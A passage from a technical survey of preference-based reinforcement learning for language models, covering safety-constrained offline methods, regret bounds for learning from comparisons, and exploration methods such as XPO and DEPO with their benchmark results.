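where the last step takes the worst possible D. If the two policies are close, the errors have little to act on. If they are far apart, the KL term works against the loss. Latham and Moharrami reach the same figure by a different inequality. The square helps only when the error is below 4β, since otherwise 2ε_r is the smaller bound. With β = 0.05, a reward error of 0.1 can cost up to 0.1, and an error of 0.01 only 0.001.

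The limit is not protected in this way, because an error in the cost moves the boundary itself, where reward still rises by λ for each extra unit of permitted cost. In the example, halving the error in A's cost from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly halves the violation, from 0.033 to 0.016, rather than quartering it. An error in A's reward does no harm in this example. If the learner estimates that reward at 0.9 instead of 1, it settles on a multiplier of 0.9 and still gives A 30% of the time.

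Both errors shrink like 1/√N, so the loss from the reward error shrinks like 1/N and the loss from the cost error like 1/√N. Increasing the dataset from 10,000 comparisons to a million divides the first loss by 100 but the second by only 10. A developer with a large dataset and a binding limit should therefore usually collect harm labels next.

### The PKU-SafeRLHF experiment

Latham and Moharrami tested the basic method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with about 74,000 training pairs and 7,000 test pairs of responses. Annotators marked the safer and the more helpful response in each pair. Safety was the objective and helpfulness the constraint, the reverse of the usual arrangement, so a violation here means too little helpfulness. They required the policy to close 70% of the gap between the reference policy's average helpfulness score and the highest average available. The policy chose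 between the two recorded responses to each prompt and did not generate text.

| | Reference policy, training pairs | Trained policy, training pairs | Trained policy, test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | −1.900 | −1.603 | −1.604 |
| Helpfulness score | −0.887 | −0.648 | −0.629 |
| Estimated violation | 0.239 | 0.0006 | 0.0000 |

All of these figures are scores from the same two learned models that the policy was meant to satisfy. They show that the search found a suitable multiplier, which also worked on new prompts. The experiment didn't test whether people would find the chosen responses safer or more helpful.

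The run also differs from the algorithms that the theorems cover. The reference policy was artificial, built from a language model's probabilities for the two recorded responses, and it did not generate the pairs. The step size followed a hand-tuned rule, and the final policy used the average of all the multipliers instead of the last one. Even if the theorems applied, the worst-case bound would be useless, because the fitted weights had a norm of about 116, and with that value for B the minimum slope γ is around 10⁻¹⁰¹.

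A small simulation with known scores is better evidence for the theory. Latham and Moharrami ran it with five random seeds, using 100 prompts with ten possible responses each. As the number of comparisons grew to 3,000, the true constraint violation and the lost reward both fell towards zero.

### Two methods from 2024

Earlier offline methods reached guarantees of this kind under different assumptions. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, observe that the best policy's formula splits into two factors:

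π_ref · exp((r − λc)/β) = [π_ref · exp(r/β)] · exp(−λc/β).

A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first and then train the resulting model for safety, with KL weight β/λ. This two-stage method is called SACPO. Each stage can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. PD-DPO also builds on DPO.

SACPO's analysis also assumes the Slater condition and scores that are linear in shared features, as Latham and Moharrami do, but its bound on the violation grows exponentially with the uncertainty divided by β. In the two-response example, if the learner has the right multiplier and both scores are uncertain by 0.05, the bound is 0.05 × e⁴, or 2.7, while even "always A" has a cost of only 0.7. Latham and Moharrami's bound would be 0.05 plus the search error. But SACPO's bound depends on the uncertainty only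 for responses that the best permitted policy gives, so it doesn't require accurate scores everywhere.

SACPO's bound also grows with any error in λ, but the method has no step for finding λ. Wachi and colleagues avoided updating it during training because evaluations of a language model are too noisy, and instead tried a range of values for β/λ. They also averaged the weights of a helpfulness-only model and a very cautious one. With GPT-4 as the judge, several of their models beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness. In some settings, the order of the two stages clearly affected the results, although in theory it shouldn't.

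One-shot dualization, by Huang and colleagues, computes the multiplier before any training. It scores a sample of the reference policy's responses, minimises the dual function on those scores, and trains the language model once with the resulting λ. With 1,000 prompts and 128 responses to each, the predicted safety improvement closely matched the improvement in the trained models, although the same safety model graded both. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the multiplier tended to be too high when the required improvement was large.

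Their bound on lost reward contains no cost error because they also assume that the truly best permitted policy is permitted under the fitted scores. Suppose the developer in the example requires an improvement of 0.1 over the reference policy. The best permitted policy then gives A 20% of the time. If the learner underestimates the gap in cost between A and B as 0.9, the estimated improvement of that policy is only 0.09 and the assumption fails. The term R·ε_c in the bound of Latham and Moharrami covers this case.

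The appendix of Huang and colleagues also shows how the error grows as the policy moves away from the data. They measure the cost error on pairs from the reference policy and multiply it by

(1 + √(E_ref[(π/π_ref)²])) / √2,

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. The factor is 1.4 if the policy doesn't move. If it raises A from 1% to 30%, the factor is 2.9, and if it raises A from 0.01% to 30%, the factor is 22.

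More recent offline work extends beyond language models. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) train policies for simulated control and driving tasks directly from preferences and safety labels.

### Testing the policy on held-out prompts

HC-RLHF, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, takes another route to a guarantee. Its upper confidence bound adds a margin for sampling error to a candidate policy's average cost on m held-out prompts:

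average + t · (standard deviation) / √m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ. If the bound is above 0, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the existing model. The chance of returning a policy whose average cost is above the limit is then at most δ.

The training stage uses a similar but inflated margin to make a pass more likely, because a policy checked repeatedly on the same prompts can look safe on them by luck. In the two-response example with δ = 10%, a policy that gives A 22.2% of the time would have about a 70% chance of passing with 100 held-out responses, and would almost always pass with 1,000.

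The guarantee assumes that the sample average is roughly normal, which is reasonable for large m, and that the prompts after release resemble those in the test. It also takes the learned cost model as the definition of harm. If that model puts A's cost at 0.6, a policy that gives A 32% of the time has an average model cost of −0.012 and will usually pass a test with a few thousand held-out prompts, even though its true average cost is 0.02. A guarantee about actual harm must control both the error from sampling prompts and the error in the scores. HC-RLHF controls only the first, while Latham and Moharrami control only the second and treat the prompts as known.

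In 30 trials with 1,000 training examples each and δ = 10%, every candidate passed the test, and none was unsafe when Chittepu and colleagues checked it on a large separate dataset. This is encouraging but not decisive, because a method that failed 10% of the time would still have a 4% chance of 30 successes in a row. They also ran one trial at each of five limits, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Greater caution did not make the model less useful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF to Safe RLHF 55% to 30% for helpfulness and 46% to 29% for harmlessness, with the rest tied.

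### Responses that the data never covered

All these guarantees hold only where the dataset provides coverage. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage to reach the best policy, while reinforcement learning that samples fresh responses during training needs only partial coverage. The paper uses "online" in a narrower sense than this report's tables do, because nobody judges the fresh responses. The paper's hybrid method uses them only for the KL penalty, so they can help keep the policy near the reference policy but provide no new information about harm.

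Suppose a third response, C, appears in none of the pairs and has a feature that no other response shares. Its cost might be −0.5 or 5. The comparisons are equally likely in both cases, so any offline algorithm will return the same policy in both. If that policy gives C 10% of the time, its average cost is 0.55 higher in one case than in the other. Nothing in the dataset shows which case is real, so C can't be certified as safe until someone judges it. The algorithm can avoid C, and it must if the reference policy gives C zero probability, because any use of C would then make the KL penalty infinite. But avoiding C also means losing whatever benefit it would have offered if it were harmless.

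## Regret bounds for learning from comparisons online

An online learner that knows nothing about a response can ask someone to compare it with another. Researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning have worked out how many comparisons such a learner needs and how much reward it loses while learning. Most of these results are for problems with no limit on harm, where the learner may try any response and is judged only on reward.

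### Regret when every round uses two policies

Annotators in this literature usually compare whole trajectories of H steps, such as a robot's movements or a conversation. A single response to a prompt is a trajectory with one step. In each of the K rounds, the learner chooses two policies, π_k and π′_k, and runs each once. An annotator then picks the better trajectory, which gives the learner one bit of information for its next choice.

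Let r(π) be the average reward of policy π. The regret after K rounds is

Regret(K) = Σ_k [r(π*) − (r(π_k) + r(π′_k))/2],

where π* is the best policy of all, since there is no limit to respect. A typical bound grows like √K, so the average loss per round shrinks like 1/√K, and dividing it by 10 takes 100 times as many rounds. An equal mixture of all the policies used falls short of π* by exactly that average, which turns a regret bound into a guarantee for a final policy.

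As Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the learner incurs regret on both trajectories but learns only from the difference between them. If both policies give the same poor response, the learner incurs the full regret for both and learns nothing. Standard proofs for learners that see numerical rewards assume that every trial that incurs regret is also fully informative, so they don't apply directly to learning from comparisons.

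### An optimistic algorithm

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, analyse an algorithm for rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, with logistic choice probabilities. It begins each round by fitting the weights ŵ to all past choices by maximum likelihood. It also keeps a matrix of the feature differences Δ_i that annotators have judged so far,

V_k = I + Σ_{i<k} Δ_iΔ_iᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, used here as a simple choice of starting value. Apart from this starting value, V_k is the number of comparisons times the covariance Σ from the offline analysis. The uncertainty of a possible comparison with feature difference Δ is

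u(Δ) = √(Δᵀ V_k⁻¹ Δ),

which is small if past comparisons have tested the same combination of features many times.

With high probability, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around ŵ in all rounds simultaneously. The ellipsoid's size ρ grows roughly like √(d log K)/γ, where γ is again the minimum slope of the logistic curve. When they do, the estimated reward gap for any Δ is wrong by at most ρ·u(Δ).

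The algorithm discards a policy π if another policy's estimated lead over π is larger than the margin of error for that pair, because π then can't be the best. This is a form of optimism, since the algorithm keeps every policy that could still be the best under the most favourable scores. From the remaining policies, it picks the two whose comparison is most uncertain.

This choice also limits the regret. Let u_k be the uncertainty of the chosen pair. As long as the ellipsoid contains the true weights, π* is a candidate, so its comparison with π_k has an uncertainty of at most u_k. Because π_k is a candidate too, its estimated shortfall against π* is at most ρu_k, and the estimate is wrong by at most another ρu_k. Neither policy in the pair can therefore fall short of π* by more than 2ρu_k, so a round with large regret must also be informative.

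Regret depends on the average features of each policy, but the annotator judges a single trajectory from each. Pacchiano and colleagues track the feature differences between the policies' averages and between the sampled trajectories, and widen the margin to cover the discrepancy.

### How the uncertainty shrinks

Suppose we add an untested response C to the earlier example, where responses A and B have rewards 1 and 0. A and C each have their own feature, and B has none. Annotators have compared A with B 100 times but have never seen C, and ρ is 3. The uncertainty for A against B is 0.1, so the learner can estimate their reward gap to within 0.3 and drop B. The uncertainty for A against C is 1, so the margin is about 3 and C remains a candidate. The learner then compares A with C until it can rule one out.

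| How far C falls short of A | Comparisons before the learner drops C | Margin of error by then | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.95 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 0.49 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 144 | 0.25 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 0.10 | 45 |

The table covers the case where the estimated gap is correct by the time the learner drops C. Regret grows by half the gap each round because one of the two responses is A.

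When the learner compares two responses, it drops whichever proves worse. A much worse response adds little total regret because the learner soon drops it. A nearly equal one takes long to rule out, but each trial adds almost no regret. Over K rounds, regret is largest when the gap between the responses is about 3/√K, just too small for the learner to detect. The regret is then about 1.5√K, which explains the square root in the regret bound.

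### The elliptical potential argument

With many features, the learner could conceivably keep meeting pairs about which it knows nothing. The elliptical potential argument shows that this must stop. Adding a comparison to V_k changes its determinant by a known factor:

det V_{k+1} = (1 + u_k²) · det V_k.

A larger determinant means an ellipsoid with a smaller volume for the same ρ, and a comparison with an uncertainty of 1 doubles the determinant. But the determinant can't keep doubling. If no feature difference is longer than 1, each round adds at most 1 to the sum of the eigenvalues of V_k, and the determinant is largest when the d eigenvalues are equal. Taking logarithms gives

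Σ_k log(1 + u_k²) ≤ d · log(1 + K/d).

The right-hand side grows very slowly with K. With ten features and 10,000 rounds, it is 69. Each round with an uncertainty above 0.5 accounts for at least 0.22 of this total, so there can be at most 310 such rounds. With a million rounds, the limit is 516.

No u_k exceeds 1 here, so u_k² ≤ 2·log(1 + u_k²). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

Σ_k u_k ≤ √(2dK · log(1 + K/d)),

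and multiplying by 2ρ bounds the regret. Since ρ contains another factor of √d and the factor 1/γ, the result is of order d√K/γ, apart from logarithms.

The inequality holds for every possible sequence of pairs, so the online bound needs no coverage assumption. Unlike in the offline case, an untested combination of features matters only if two candidates differ in it, and their comparison is then so uncertain that the learner will soon choose it or an even more uncertain one.

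The bound still contains the factor 1/γ, which can make it very weak. With 768 features and a largest reward gap of 5, d/γ is about 115,000. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees an average loss below one point only after more than 13 billion rounds. It describes how regret grows in the worst case, but developers can't use it to work out how many comparisons to buy.

### From the first guarantee to general rewards

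Novoseller and colleagues had already proved the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning, using dueling posterior sampling, a method that needs no explicit margins. It keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and over how actions change the environment. In each round it draws two complete models from the distribution, computes the best policy for each and compares the results. The two policies tend to differ while the distribution is wide, and both converge on the best one as it narrows.

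The guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds, and only on average over problems drawn from the prior distribution. It also assumes that choice probabilities rise linearly with the reward gap, without the flat ends of the logistic curve. In three simulated tasks, the method was competitive with one that was given the numerical rewards, including when the simulated choices followed a logistic curve.

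Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, extend the optimistic approach from finite tables of states and actions to general classes of functions. They replace d with the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which functions that nearly agree on all earlier pairs can still differ substantially on the next one. They assume no reward function, only that some policy wins at least half the time against every other, and they measure regret by how far that policy's winning probability exceeds one half.

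For linear problems, they also prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound except for logarithms and a factor of √H, so no algorithm can in general achieve regret that grows more slowly than order d√K. Their linear upper bound has no factor of 1/γ only because it assumes that the choice probability itself is linear in the features. If the probability follows a logistic curve instead, their eluder dimension grows with the square of the ratio between the curve's steepest and flattest slopes, which brings back the 1/γ factor.

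### Reusing ordinary reinforcement learning

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that a learner can often use an existing algorithm for numerical rewards to learn from comparisons. An interface between the algorithm and the annotators keeps a set of reward functions consistent with the data. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether these functions all give nearly the same reward gap between that trajectory and a fixed trajectory τ₀. If they do, the interface returns an estimate of the gap without requesting comparisons. Otherwise, annotators compare the two trajectories many times, and the interface converts the share of wins into a reward gap and narrows the set.

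If the algorithm tolerates small reward errors, it needs no more trajectories than it would with true rewards. The number of comparisons depends on how hard the reward is to learn, not on how many trajectories the algorithm uses. This guarantee covers only the final policy. For regret, Wang and colleagues modify an optimistic algorithm and obtain a bound of order √K for many problems. Their regret counts one policy per round because the other trajectory is always τ₀.

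They also prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the link function is unknown, or if its slope has no positive lower bound. Suppose one policy leads to a good or a bad outcome with equal probability, and another always leads to a middling one. Annotators who never make mistakes reveal only the order of the three outcomes, so the learner can't tell whether the middling outcome is worth more or less than the average of the other two.

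### Exploring at random

The optimistic algorithms of Pacchiano and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues must search over all policies for the most uncertain pair, and no efficient method for this search is known, even for finite tables of states and actions. Methods for language models usually add an exploration bonus to the training objective instead. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) avoids the search by adding random noise to the fitted reward and to the estimates of future reward, with more noise where data are scarce. The learner then uses standard methods to compute the best policy for the noisy estimates.

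In the example, suppose the noise in each estimated gap has a standard deviation equal to the margin of error. With no data on C and an estimated lead of 1 for A, a random draw puts C ahead 37% of the time. If C's true shortfall is 0.5, the chance drops to about 16% after 36 comparisons of A with C and 2% after 144. The learner therefore explores less as it gathers data, without computing which pair is most uncertain.

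Wu and Sun compare a trajectory from each new policy with one from the previous round's policy, because two trajectories from the same policy become more alike as the policy converges, and comparing them then gives little information. The learner also does not ask the annotator about a pair when randomly drawn reward functions nearly agree on it. This was the first algorithm of its kind to combine a polynomial running time with a worst-case regret bound that grows more slowly than K, though the proof requires transitions that are linear in known features.

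Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop that requirement by assuming access to a solver that finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward. They draw random reward weights around the current estimate and reduce the dependence on the number of features, d, from d³ to d^(3/2). A second version centres the draws on zero, so it explores without trying to earn reward. Its final policy falls short of the optimum by about √(d³/(γK)), but it may lose reward at a constant rate throughout training.

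They also adapt the algorithm to the way people work by requesting judgements in batches. The algorithm collects pairs until the determinant of V_k has grown by a fixed factor, then sends out a batch to be judged. If that factor is two, the potential argument gives at most 100 batches in the setting with ten features and 10,000 rounds. For each batch, the algorithm uses experimental design to select the comparisons that raise the determinant most, stopping once they provide as much information as judging every pair once.

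In the worst case, achieving regret of order √K still requires a number of comparisons proportional to K. On a simulated cart-pole balancing task, however, the version with experimental design performed best and needed far fewer comparisons than the others. A program generated the preferences from the task's true reward, so the experiment did not test how the method works with human annotators.

The table gives the bounds in the notation used here, without constants and logarithms unless shown. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

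| Work | Bound | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Novoseller and colleagues | Regret of \|S\|√(2\|A\|T log \|A\|) after T actions, as T grows | Linear choice probabilities; average over a prior |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Regret of d√K/γ, plus terms in \|S\|, \|A\| and H if transitions are unknown | Logistic choices; no efficient computation |
| Chen and colleagues (2022) | Regret of d₁√(HK) + d₂√K, with d₁ features for transitions and d₂ for preferences | Linear choice probabilities; regret in winning probability |
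| Wang and colleagues | Near-optimal final policy after d²/(γ²g²) comparisons | Known link function; algorithm tolerates reward errors of g |
| Wu and Sun | Regret of d³√(K/γ), as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues report it | Linear transitions |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Regret of √(d³K/γ) | Logistic choices; solver for any given reward |

The bound √(d³K/γ) is smaller than d√K/γ only when 1/γ exceeds d, which happens when the range of rewards is wide.

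A developer who cares only about the released model can instead use simple regret, which ignores losses during training. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) minimise simple regret by starting from an offline dataset and then comparing policies drawn from the posterior distribution. Their bound shrinks like 1/√K and is smaller when the offline data already identify a nearly optimal policy. Knowing how reliable the original rater was helps further.

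### Several imperfect annotators

All these bounds assume that every choice comes from the same true reward. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead studies M sources that judge every pair, each with its own systematic errors. They assume that each source's errors in choice probabilities total at most ω over all K rounds. In each round the learner compares one new policy with a fixed reference policy, and regret counts only the new policy's shortfall in winning probability.

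Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it is very uncertain about, so that a biased answer there can't distort the estimates much. Its regret is of order √(K/M) + ω, and they prove that no algorithm can do better than the larger of the two terms. With 10,000 rounds, moving from one source to four cuts the first term from 100 to 50, but adding sources never reduces the second. A learner that treats all answers as correct can have regret of order ω√K. For ω = 50, an average error of half a percentage point per round, that is 5,000 out of a possible 10,000.

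A fixed total ω is a strong assumption. If an annotator makes the same error in every round, ω grows in proportion to K, and the average loss does not go to zero.

### What changes under a limit on harm

The confidence sets carry over to a constrained problem. If annotators judge the same pairs for helpfulness and harm, the same matrix V_k describes the uncertainty in both scores, and the potential argument bounds both. Yes-or-no harm labels, which fix the zero point of the harm score, need a second matrix built from the features of single responses, but the algebra is the same. The lower bound on the slope matters more here because a limit on average harm depends on the size of the harm scores, not just their order.

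The rule for dropping policies doesn't work under a safety constraint. In the example, the unconstrained learner drops B because A certainly has the higher reward. But if A's cost is 0.7 and B's is −0.3, the best permitted policy gives B 70% of the time. A constrained learner has to be optimistic about a combination of two uncertain scores, and the right combination depends on the multiplier, which is also unknown. O-PD-DPO, the online version of Wei and colleagues' PD-DPO, adds exploration bonuses that make it optimistic about both scores, and it adjusts the multiplier in every round.

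Constraint violation also needs its own bound, because a round that violates the constraint can have negative regret and offset positive regret from other rounds.

The unconstrained learner can show annotators anything. If C has a cost of 5 and a reward 0.5 below A's, the learner compares the two 36 times before dropping C. The average cost of each pair is 2.85, and the excess over the limit totals 103, while the regret is only 9. Conservative dueling bandits allow some exploration while keeping performance close to a baseline policy's.

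## Choosing which responses to compare

The optimistic algorithms of the previous section search over all policies for the most uncertain pair, which is infeasible for a language model. Developers also can't update a large model after every comparison, so they update it in a few large rounds. Xiong and colleagues analyse this batch setting. In their theoretical algorithm, a main policy maximises the fitted reward minus the KL penalty. A second policy, the "enhancer", generates the other response in each pair and should differ from the main policy where the reward gap is most uncertain. In practice, the researchers use a variant of the main policy as the enhancer. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, their method reached a win rate of 34.79% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with a fixed reference set.

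The KL penalty is relative to the original reference policy in every round. Some other iterative methods reset the reference policy to the latest model each time. With a fixed reward r, three such rounds multiply the original probabilities by exp(3r/β), as if β were a third as large.

### When the model's own randomness is not enough

Most online methods for language models build on direct preference optimisation (DPO). The closed-form solution for the best policy can be turned round to give the reward that a policy implies:

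r(x, y) = m_π(x, y) + β log Z(x), where m_π(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The term with Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. DPO therefore minimises the sum of −log σ(m_π(winner) − m_π(loser)) directly over policies. Online DPO, a form of passive exploration, draws both responses from the current policy, adds the annotator's choice to the dataset and fits the policy again.

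Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can fail even with two possible responses. Suppose A and B from the earlier example have rewards 1 and 0, β is 0.05, there is no limit on harm, and the reference policy gives A only once in 22,000 responses. The best policy multiplies the odds of A by exp(1/0.05), or about 485 million, so it almost always gives A. Even after subtracting a KL penalty of 0.5, it scores 0.5 higher than the reference policy. Online DPO starts from the reference policy and nearly always draws B twice. Such a pair provides no information, so training on it doesn't change the policy. On average, the first A appears after about 11,000 pairs.

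Their general result covers any β below about 0.087. For each such β, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best. That is about 260 rounds for β = 0.02 and 134,000 for β = 0.01. Values this small are realistic, since Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the best settings reported for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were around 0.01 and 0.02. The figures also depend on the units of reward, because the result depends on the size of the reward gap relative to β.

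Larger batches don't solve the problem. If the policy rarely gives A, collecting many pairs before each update only gives annotators more copies of B to read. Xie and colleagues note that their conclusion also applies to batched online DPO and offline DPO.

### Adding optimism to DPO

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method that Xie and colleagues propose, changes online DPO in two ways. It draws only one response from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference policy. It also adds one term to the loss and chooses the policy that minimises

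α · Σ log π(ỹ) − Σ log σ(m_π(winner) − m_π(loser)),

where α ≥ 0 sets the strength of the exploration. The added term penalises the policy for giving probability to responses that the reference policy has already produced. Probability taken from those responses has to go elsewhere.

This is a form of optimism, although the loss contains no estimate of uncertainty. Rearranging the formula for the implied reward gives

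−β log π(ỹ) = β log Z − r(ỹ) − β log π_ref(ỹ).

The last term is fixed, and β log Z is the value of the best policy under the implied rewards. Lowering log π(ỹ) therefore means choosing rewards that widen the gap between the best policy's value and the reward of the reference policy's responses. Among rewards that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO favours those with the largest gap.

In the example, both responses in the first round are B. Every policy fits that comparison equally well, so the exploration term alone determines the next policy, and it makes B as unlikely as the set of allowed policies permits. In the next round, the current policy produces A, the reference policy produces B, and an annotator compares them. XPO finds A after one update instead of thousands. If A had been the worse response, a few more comparisons would have outweighed the exploration term.

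After K rounds, the best of XPO's policies falls short of the optimum by at most about

(V + R) · e^(2R) · √(C · log|Π| / K),

where R is the range of rewards, V is the largest size that the implied reward m_π can reach, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The coverability C asks how well a single, ideally chosen distribution of responses could cover every candidate policy. With two responses, drawing each half the time makes C at most 2, however rarely the reference policy gives A. The bound therefore has no factor of exp(1/β).

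The factor e^(2R) remains because the logistic curve is flat at its ends. The guarantee assumes that the learner can minimise the loss exactly, but the exploration term makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to become harder as β shrinks. The guarantee covers only the best policy produced, which the developer has to identify with validation data.

They tested XPO for three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with another model supplying the preferences. XPO scored 29.35 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, both chat benchmarks. The same procedure without the exploration term scored 27.33 and 24.9. They warn that scores can vary by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, which is more than either gain.

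### The other response in the pair

When annotators compare an uncertain response with the wrong alternative, the comparison provides little information about that response. Li and Yan prove this for two common ways of choosing pairs.

The first is the rule of VPO, an algorithm that draws both responses from an optimistic policy. VPO measures optimism relative to a fixed "calibration" policy. Suppose there are three responses, G with a reward of 1 and two others with a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each a third of the time, and the calibration policy gives G more than half the time. Until G has been compared with another response, the most favourable scores place at least one of the others R above G. VPO then gives G with a probability of at most exp(−R/β). It keeps comparing the two poor responses with each other, although it is uncertain about how far they are from G. With probability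 at least 16%, every policy from the second round up to round ½·exp(R/β) falls at least 0.5 short of the best. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, regret in that case grows linearly for more than 240 million rounds. Poor coverage by the reference policy isn't the cause, since it gives G a third of the time.

Drawing one response from the reference policy, as XPO does, avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose the three responses have rewards of 10, 8 and 0, and the reference policy gives the worst one almost always and each of the others once in 20,000 responses. Annotators then mostly compare a good response with the worst one. The response worth 10 wins 99.995% of these comparisons and the response worth 8 wins 99.97%, so the learner can't tell them apart. As long as both have won every comparison, it assigns both the highest possible reward and gives each half the time. With β = 0.05, this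 loses nearly 1 point of reward per round. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, a loss of at least 0.01 persists for about 11,000 rounds. Their result is consistent with XPO's guarantee, because e^(2R) is 485 million when R is 10.

Comparing the two good responses directly would quickly show which is better, since the better one wins 88% of the time. Li and Yan therefore compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and they measure optimism relative to the latest policy. As the policy improves, so does the response it is compared with. The regret of their method grows like K^((β+1)/(β+2)), or K^0.51 for β = 0.05, and depends only polynomially on the reward range and the number of responses. A poor reference policy adds a factor that is also raised to the power β, which in the example is 20,000^0.05, or 1.6. They prove this only for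 a finite list of responses to a single prompt. They conjecture that the regret of any method free of exponential factors must grow faster than √K.

Chen and colleagues (2025) had already removed the exponential dependence on the reward range, which Xie and colleagues had left as an open problem. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, measures progress by the probability of beating a sampling policy, so the analysis doesn't have to divide by the slope of the logistic curve in every comparison. The improved policy periodically replaces the sampling policy. In the example with rewards of 10, 8 and 0, moving from the response worth 8 to the one worth 10 raises the chance of beating the worst response by only 0.03 percentage points. Once the sampling policy gives the response worth 8, the same improvement raises the chance of winning from 50% to 88%, because the comparison is back on the steep part of the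 curve.

An experiment with language models also supports using stronger alternatives. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one model on pairs drawn entirely from the current policy and another on pairs from the previous policy and the reference policy. After three rounds, the first model had an average reward of 0.21 and the second had −2.63. Their win rates were much closer, at 92.5% and 91.7%.

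### Rare responses and uncertain responses

XPO penalises responses that the reference policy gives often, so it treats rarity under that policy as a sign of uncertainty. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) examine whether such bonuses favour unexplored responses. The usual theoretical bonus is the value of the best policy under the reward being fitted, and it is added during that fitting. They prove that this bonus has no effect on the policy when there is a KL penalty.

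The reason is the free constant b(x), which also made it impossible to set an absolute limit from comparisons. Every reward that leads to a policy π has the form m_π(x, y) + b(x), and the value of the best policy under that reward equals the average of b(x). A learner can therefore collect the bonus by raising all scores equally, which changes neither the fit to the comparisons nor the policy.

The bonus does harm with some other penalties. If forward KL divergence replaces the usual penalty, the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's responses. This average is largest when π equals π_ref, so the bonus pulls the policy back towards responses the reference policy already makes likely.

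Under the ordinary KL penalty, this criticism does not apply to the exploration terms that developers use in practice. VPO subtracts the average score of its calibration policy's responses, which cancels b(x). Doing the same with the reference policy's responses gives XPO's term. Li, Oh and Li accept both as special cases of their general exploratory bonus (GEB), which must favour a response more strongly the less often the reference policy gives it. In its simplest form under KL, GEB penalises the probability π(y|x) of responses drawn from the reference policy, whereas XPO penalises its logarithm.

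On ordinary prompts the gains were small. With a Mistral model, DPO's win rate over the starting model was 78.4%, XPO's was 79.7%, and the three versions of GEB ranged from 79.7% to 81.0%. The difference was clearer on mathematics problems chosen to need exploration. Li, Oh and Li removed every training problem that their starting model could solve in two attempts, which left about 12,000 of 17,000. The model trained with DPO solved 23% of problems from the AIME 2025 competition at least once in 16 attempts, compared with between 28% and 29% for GEB. A program checked the answers in training, so this experiment tests the search for rare correct answers but not learning from human preferences.

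Rarity under the reference policy is still an imperfect guide. Annotators may have judged a rare response many times in earlier rounds, after which it deserves no bonus. Zhang and colleagues instead measure uncertainty from the comparisons collected so far. Their method, DEPO, uses the matrix V_k and the uncertainty u(Δ) from the previous section. It takes its features from the language model's last layer, averages them over the response and compresses them to 512 numbers. The theoretical bonus is the average of

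σ(m_π(x, y) − m_π(x, y′) + w · u(Δ)),

where y comes from the policy, y′ from a sampling policy, and w sets the width of the margin. This is an optimistic estimate of the chance that y wins. To save computation, the practical version applies a similar term only to stored pairs, so it doesn't directly reward a response that nobody has judged.

Despite the name "data-dependent", the theory can improve the exploration term only in constants and logarithms. Zhang and colleagues replace a term of order d√K with one of order √(dK/s), where s is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of feature differences in any round. Both terms still contain a factor exponential in the size of the reward weights. Zhang and colleagues also assume that no feature difference is longer than 1, so s can't exceed 1/d and the new expression is never smaller than d√K.

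The experimental results are more favourable. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with each method. They also trained a Qwen model on programming problems.

| Method | Score on AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate on held-out prompts | Medium-difficulty programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 72.5% | 14.5% |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9% | 15.2% |
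| SE-POPO | 40.1 | 73.2% | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1% | 18.8% |

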